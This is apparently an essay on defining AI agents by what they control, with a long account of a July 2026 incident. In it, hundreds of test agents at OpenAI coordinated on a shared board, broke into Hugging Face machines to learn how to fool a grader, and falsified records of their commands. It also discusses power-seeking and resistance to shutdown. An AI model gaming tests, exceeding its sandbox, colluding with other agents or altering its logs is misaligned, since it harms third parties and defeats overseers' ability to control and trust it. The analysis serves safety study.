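If a single boundary encloses both the woman and the AI system, the system's random bit becomes part of the viscera. Anyone who knows the viscera then knows what she will choose, and information about the rest of the world doesn't improve the prediction. Infiltration across the larger boundary is therefore 0 − 0 = 0. Because the AI system can bring about or prevent either choice, her choice now belongs to its control-defined self, and its control over her is an internal event.

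The system could also force her to choose 1 every time:

| Who sets the choice | Infiltration at her boundary | Infiltration at the boundary around both | Error in predicting her by her old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI system, at random | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI system, always 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All figures are in bits per step. In the last row, the AI system controls her completely, yet infiltration is zero even at her own boundary, because if everyone knows that she will choose 1, no uncertainty remains for the environment to resolve. The last column uses another of Critch's measures, which compares what a system does with what a decision rule predicts. Her old rule gave each choice a probability of one half, so it is wrong by one bit per step whenever the AI system decides. But it would be equally wrong if she decided on her own to choose 1 from then on. Telling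 the two cases apart would require changing the AI system's setting and seeing whether her choice changed, much as Liu's method changes an agent's actions to find out what they affect.

### Why growth alone does not excuse the takeover

The results for the two boundaries do not contradict each other. Infiltration can be zero at the larger boundary while the bit still crosses the smaller one, just as skin can be intact while a cell underneath has burst. A protector that keeps measuring at the woman's boundary will still find the violation, however large the AI system's self becomes. So defining agents by what they control conflicts with respect for boundaries only if we add a further premise.

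That premise could be that boundaries cannot overlap. Each thing would then belong to at most one system, and the woman would no longer have a boundary of her own once the AI system had absorbed her choice. Critch's definition doesn't require this, and his examples suggest that boundaries can overlap. They include cell membranes, human skin, the fence around a family's yard and national borders, each of which can lie inside the next.

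The conflict also arises if the protector looks for boundaries afresh after the takeover. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI system might find people's boundaries by analysing causes and effects in the world. This could go wrong with a program like the one in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, which tries larger groups whenever a boundary leaks too much. The woman's boundary now leaks one bit per step, so at a strict setting the program might accept her and the AI system only as a single agent. The more completely a system took someone over, the less likely such a protector would be to detect that there had been a separate person to protect.

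### Older boundaries and boundaries inside boundaries

A protector could avoid this by recording everyone's boundaries before powerful AI systems can interfere with them, and measuring at those boundaries from then on. The woman's stolen bit would then stay visible. But a child born a year later would not be in the record. If the woman later received a pacemaker, it would fall outside her recorded boundary, and other people could tamper with it freely. And if someone else already controlled her when the record was made, the record might protect his control over her. Updating the record would solve these problems, but a takeover also changes boundaries, so the protector would need a way to tell which changes to accept.

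Allowing one boundary to sit inside another removes the premise that boundaries must not overlap. The woman's boundary then remains inside the AI system's larger one, where the system violates it. Nesting doesn't help a protector that can no longer detect the inner boundary, so it would probably have to be combined with an earlier record of that boundary.

Because boundaries nest, a rule that defended all of them would also protect too much. It would have to stop immune cells from killing infected cells. Dalrymple proposes concentrating on moral patients, beings whose interests matter morally. He means humans above all, though he would also give some weight to the boundaries of animals and plants, and perhaps of nations and institutions. This is a sensible way to choose which boundaries to protect, but the choice comes from ethics, since the formula for infiltration applies equally well to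 a woman, a tumour or an army.

### Consent that the AI system can produce

Consent through one's own decision process separates the two paramecia from an attacker and its victim, and surgery from assault. Dalrymple points out that without some procedure for consent, an overzealous protector would stop a surgeon from cutting into a patient, even to remove a tumour. He credits Critch with a wider vision of "boundary protocols" that would allow for such consent. He would prefer these protocols to his own proposal, but does not see how to work out the mathematics.

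In the one-bit example, the woman never agreed to the link, so the takeover is a violation. But suppose her bit records whether she consents, with 1 meaning "I consent". Once the AI system controls the bit, it can give consent on her behalf at every step. For her consent to count, she would have to give it before the takeover and have a way to withdraw it that the system could not block.

The system might control her choices without a link to her nerves. Suppose it displays a 0 or a 1 on a screen, and she trusts it so much that she always chooses the number she sees. The system determines every choice, but infiltration is zero because its influence passes through her perceptions. If it lies to her about a contract and she signs, her decision process has still worked as it always does. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly objects that knowing you can be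 hijacked only through your normal inputs is little comfort. Gertler's Elsa, who let a demon direct her thoughts, is an extreme case.

Critch later described a broader kind of respect in a passage quoted in the 2023 compilation. He writes that an AI system should not interfere with people's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that reduce their ability to decide whether to correct it. This would rule out the lie about the contract if signing it meant giving up the right to switch the system off. But everything people read affects their thinking, so someone has to judge which effects reduce their ability to decide, and the formula for infiltration can't identify them.

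Dalrymple's plan tries to limit manipulation by limiting what comes out of the sealed computer. In a discussion below his list, a commenter worried about AI-powered persuasion that drives people effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this danger without first settling what people ought to value. Dalrymple replied that the system would only present a plan and a proof that the plan met a specification, and would never argue with people about values. People would already have written the specification, with help from AI assistants no smarter than themselves. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language, in which case its plans might well involve persuading them. His reply addresses what the system tells its supervisors more fully than how its plans would affect everyone else.

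### Legal rights in place of detected boundaries

The law already protects people's bodies, homes and property without measuring information. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes that every AI system should respect rights of this kind as limits on how it pursues its goals. A robot whose goal is to keep a house clean, for example, must not injure visitors or damage their belongings. Regulators could set the same limits for many systems with different goals. The paper doesn't present these rights as the only limits AI systems need.

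This remedy handles the one-bit example well, because the woman has the same rights after the takeover as before, whatever a program infers from her behaviour. Courts have also long dealt with contracts that people signed because of fraud or threats, so the law handles manipulated consent better than a measure of infiltration does, at least when somebody discovers the manipulation.

A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad likewise suggests that AI systems could follow the boundaries that the law protects, which would make the systems easier to deploy. The commenter lists cases that seem to depend on people's preferences, such as when a fetus gains its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone may serve a guest. Countries answer these questions differently. Legal terms also need a precise translation before a program can check a proof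 about them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that writing specifications becomes harder as AI systems work in more open-ended settings.

Newly created agents are a problem for the law as well as for a dated record. A child has rights from birth, but an AI agent has none unless lawmakers grant them. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes Dalrymple's 2022 idea for a "night watchman", a powerful AI system that would only keep its citizens secure. Those citizens might include other AI systems. If every new copy of a program became a citizen, a coding agent that started a thousand subagents would create a thousand boundaries, and an operator might need the subagents' consent to stop them. If copies never became citizens, nobody would protect any that could suffer.

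### Depending on a system that never intrudes

None of these remedies deals with slow dependence. A commenter on the 2023 compilation imagines an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. The system reaches people only through their senses, and they may have willingly agreed to each stage. It doesn't violate any boundary, recorded or nested, and the law may not require a supplier to continue after its contract ends. The compilation's author replied that the system would be stealing from people if it had promised to support them, but it may never have made such a promise.

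Critch's definition provides a partial answer, because a living system's survival also depends on a hospitable environment. A protector could use this condition to object when people were about to lose the skills and machinery they needed to survive. But that would give the protector a much larger job than keeping intruders out. If it had to guarantee food and electricity, it would need considerable control over the economy, and people might end up depending on the protector instead.

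### Whether an agent would defend what it has absorbed

The living systems Critch describes act to keep themselves going. If an AI system did the same and drew its boundary around everything it controlled, the woman's choices would be part of what it acted to preserve. It would treat doctors who tried to cut the link to her nerves as removing one of its parts. A protector that recognized only the larger boundary would agree, because the doctors come from outside that boundary and the AI system has not consented. A rule meant to protect people would then protect the AI system from the doctors trying to free her.

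But preserving oneself doesn't require keeping every part. People cut their hair and donate kidneys, and some lizards shed their tails to escape predators. Critch requires a living system to maintain the division between its inside and outside, which it can do with a smaller inside. A coding agent could give up a rented server and still have viscera, actions and perceptions. It would have a reason to defend the server as part of itself only if it aimed to keep its present extent or could not continue without that server.

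Wanting to keep everything it has absorbed gives an agent no more right to it than the thief has to the rental car. Recognizing nested boundaries respects the woman's claim to her own choices, because the larger system's boundary then doesn't entitle it to keep what it took from the smaller one.

### Reasons for gaining power that need no self

An agent may also resist losing the server for reasons unrelated to where it draws its boundary. Resources help with almost any task, so an agent has an instrumental reason to acquire them, as a means to something else. Dalrymple's list cites Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Alex Turner's post *Seeking power is often convergently instrumental* for this argument. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) adds that an agent pursuing a goal has instrumental reasons to resist being shut down or modified.

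Suppose a coding agent has to keep a website online for a day, and a server gets through the day without failing 99 percent of the time. If a second server fails independently of the first, the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999

An agent that cares only about the website gains by renting the second server, whether it regards the server as part of itself, as a tool or as somebody else's property. A similar argument applies to keeping options open. One choice might lead to a single final outcome, while another lets the agent pick between two others later. If the agent is equally likely to prefer each of the three outcomes most, the second choice is better for it two times out of three.

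An operator could try to tell the two motives apart by offering to take back the server and keep the website online just as reliably. An agent that needed the server only to keep the website online would lose nothing by accepting, if it trusted the operator, while an agent that defended the server as part of itself would still object. The test is imperfect because an agent might also refuse out of distrust.

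Dalrymple's measures address the instrumental reason for acquiring power. He would stop counting improvements in the probability of success above a reasonable level, such as 98 percent. The agent already exceeds that level with one server, so it would gain nothing from the second. He would also build in a timer that shuts the system down, so that power would be worth acquiring only if it helped quickly. Neither measure would stop an agent that valued its own size for its own sake, because having more servers would be part of its goal.

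He also proposes penalizing AI systems for making the world differ from how it would have gone without powerful AI systems, but he recognizes that this could backfire. If the forecast of that world has a town's residents driving to work on Tuesday, a system that loses points whenever events depart from the forecast has a reason to make sure they drive. It would then control people to keep its measured effect on the world small.

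To remove this incentive, Dalrymple would have the system consider a wide range of forecasts of human behaviour without assigning them exact probabilities. The penalty would depend on the largest departure the system might cause from any of these forecasts. Forcing everyone to drive would match one forecast but depart sharply from another in which they stayed at home, so he expects the system's best option would be to leave them alone. The commenter who raised the danger of persuasion replied that any useful plan has countless side effects on people's lives, and could not see how the penalty would allow those while still ruling out propaganda.

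## The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The coding agent that rents a second server to keep a website online is hypothetical. In July 2026, hundreds of real agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took control of machines there. Their goal, to pass a test OpenAI was giving them, was almost as limited as keeping a website online.

### From a message board to another company's machines

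The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well AI models can attack software. Each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, each a separate agent with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help in an internal service that all the runs shared. Other agents found the request and replied.

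The fullest account of what followed is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, ran about 95 percent of the attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, ran the rest.

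Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden data without doing the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader and turned to Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked.

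On July 11, agents began reading data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon one of them ran its own commands there. By July 13, they had run commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

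### One attacker or seven hundred

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and says the company does not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face's later timeline still refers to a single agent, now "driven by a combination of OpenAI models", and says it was inside the company's systems for about two and a half days (quoted in skybrian's forum post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI prefers the term "agent collective".

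These descriptions partly reflect the records each investigator had. Hugging Face worked mainly from records of the attacker's actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions, sorted into some 6,280 clusters. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and could trace almost any message to the run that wrote it. A series of actions that looks like one attacker's campaign from outside can, in the transcripts, look like hundreds of agents arguing over what to do next.

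The agents made some decisions as a group. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the plan as deception, and the first agent dropped it. At other times they coordinated poorly. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and another complained that it had ordered a wait and someone had overwritten a shared file anyway.

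### What each definition counts as the agent

At first, each run controlled little beyond its own sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which it worked. The board then let the runs influence one another, but the coordinators did not control the other agents because they could not ensure that the others would obey. A leading coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients could refuse. One agent promised to join an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, and then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead only after another agent urged it to keep its word.

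Inside Hugging Face, the agents had more control as a group than any of them had alone. They shared the access they gained, so one could often undo what another had done. Together they could decide which commands ran on the machines they had reached, as long as they coordinated and Hugging Face did not lock them out. If an agent is defined as everything it dependably controls, those machines were part of the group for a few days.

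A company can control a group of agents without controlling everything the group controls. OpenAI could start and stop the runs, so they were within the company's own control-defined self, but the Hugging Face machines were outside it. OpenAI could have kept its agents from using those machines by ending the runs, but it did not know the agents had access and could not reliably direct how they used it.

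The boundary a Markov blanket gives an agent depends on the variables chosen. If the blanket is the text going into and out of each run's language model, each run was a separate agent throughout, however many machines it could command. A method that groups things by the information they share, as Zarncke's program does, might have merged the runs even before they communicated, because most were copies of one model facing similar problems. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very terse messages immediately, and suggest this similarity may be why. The method might also have included the Hugging Face machines once they were carrying out the agents' commands and returning results.

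| Period | Who controlled what | What shared information might group together | Main candidate for legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8, before the board | Each run controlled its sandbox | Single runs, or all copies of a model | OpenAI |
| July 9–10 | The group could do some things that no single run could | The runs that used the board | OpenAI |
| July 11–13 | The group controlled machines at Hugging Face | The group and those machines | OpenAI |
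| After July 13 | Hugging Face controlled its machines again | The group and those machines, until new data outweighed the old | OpenAI |

The last column stays the same because legal responsibility falls on people and organizations, and OpenAI chose to run the test. Whether OpenAI is liable is a separate question. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face went to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were involved. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, which doesn't rule out carelessness.

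OpenAI's prior knowledge probably matters more to that question than which runs took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On June 27, for example, staff traced an alert to an earlier group of ExploitGym agents that had turned the same internal service into a message board, but decided the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI discovered agents had gained administrator-level access to the service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

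### Whether the agents wanted to grow

The group's control grew enormously, but there is little sign that its members wanted growth for its own sake. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around 8 to 9 a.m. on July 11, the busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
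| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. OpenAI's report and Fortune (2026) put more weight on stealing solutions. Fortune also quotes a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On either account, the agents took control of Hugging Face's machines in order to pass the test.

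The 66 agents that showed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials are the best evidence that some agents wanted more power. But infrastructure and credentials could help with almost any way of cheating, so an agent had reason to want them even if it did not care about its own size. The other 34 joined without any such interest being detected. The group could therefore gain control of new machines even though many of its members were only looking for information.

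This evidence has weaknesses. The AI system that sorted the motives was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour.

The agents' actions point in the same direction, though not uniformly. The coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but the investigators can't be sure because its run ended soon afterwards. Another agent had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use the key that way because of the ethical risks, though it kept using its stolen credentials. But on July 13, agents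 regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal service, and the investigators do not know what they used it for, if anything. An agent that collects access before it has a use for it may only be keeping its options open, but from the outside it looks much like an agent that values power for its own sake.

### What the agents called themselves

The agents described one another as peers, a team, a swarm and a collective. "We should obey collective," one wrote in its reasoning. Yet they usually treated themselves as separate individuals. Many named themselves after their tasks, and an agent with the same task as the board's founder chose a name to distinguish the two. In the investigators' paraphrase, it called the founder its predecessor, even though the founder was still running.

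An agent's use of "we" does not reliably show where it drew its boundary. One agent with plenty of its budget left considered ending its run early to give the others information about the grader. It wrote that this would help the "team" but forfeit "our chance", where "our" referred only to its own run. It concluded that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to nothing. The agent did not identify completely with the group, since it weighed its own chance separately, but it also cared about more than its own result, or it would have had no reason to help.

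On July 13, some of the agents began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. They needed to know which agent had sent a message because whether to follow an order to proceed or stop depended on who gave it.

The agents sometimes described what they had gained as possessions. When one found working credentials, it wrote, "We now have existing HF accounts." But the investigators' main account quotes no agent describing Hugging Face's machines as part of itself or of the group, and it doesn't report whether anyone searched for such statements. The record therefore doesn't show whether any agent drew its own boundary by what it controlled. Even an explicit statement that one did would be weak evidence, since a model that learned from human writing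 could pick up such language without acting on it.

### How the group lost control

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the runs stopped at once, including those of all eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was. The group's reach still grew for almost another day, as the remaining agents gained access to more of Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded the private code early on July 13.

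Later that day, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. One agent found that its credential no longer worked and told the others that this method of attack could no longer be used. Another thought an error message indicated a temporary fault and decided to wait. If the group is defined by what it controls, the machines were no longer part of it, whether or not the agents realized this. The loss required neither their agreement nor a change to their programs.

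Others could still reach some of what the agents had taken. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, and the next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Also on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI, a power the earlier agents no longer had. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on July 20, and by July 25 it had shut down the research model that had driven the attack.

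### Who is answerable afterwards

By the time investigators arrived at the end of July, Hugging Face controlled its own machines again. A definition based on who controlled the machines at that point would identify Hugging Face, the victim, as the responsible agent. A thief who abandons a stolen car is still responsible for the pedestrian he hit, and an agent that has lost or given up its access should likewise remain responsible for what it did. The definition therefore has to take into account who controlled what, and when.

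For July 11 to 13, the answer to that question is a group of runs. Responsibility is harder to divide among them because one agent found the credentials, a second confirmed a way to use them, and a third ran the first commands. Stopping any one of them might not have stopped the attack, since others quickly copied successful methods. The runs are also over, so they can't compensate Hugging Face, and punishing their model's stored weights would make little sense.

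It is more useful here to ask who could have *prevented* the outcome. OpenAI had that power from the moment it started the test until it ended the runs, and OpenAI, unlike the runs, still exists. But the power to prevent something is only half of control, and it does not establish fault. Hugging Face could also have prevented the intrusion by fixing the weaknesses in its systems earlier, but that does not make it responsible for the attack. To distinguish the two companies' responsibility, we need to know who created the danger, who had been warned and who owed a duty to whom, and we cannot determine any of these from an agent's boundary.

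Working out who controlled what depends on good records, and the agents had tried to alter theirs to deceive the grader. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain false entries about the commands that an agent ran. The false entries that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler changes. An agent that can rewrite the record of its own actions also controls that record, so investigators need another copy that it can't reach.
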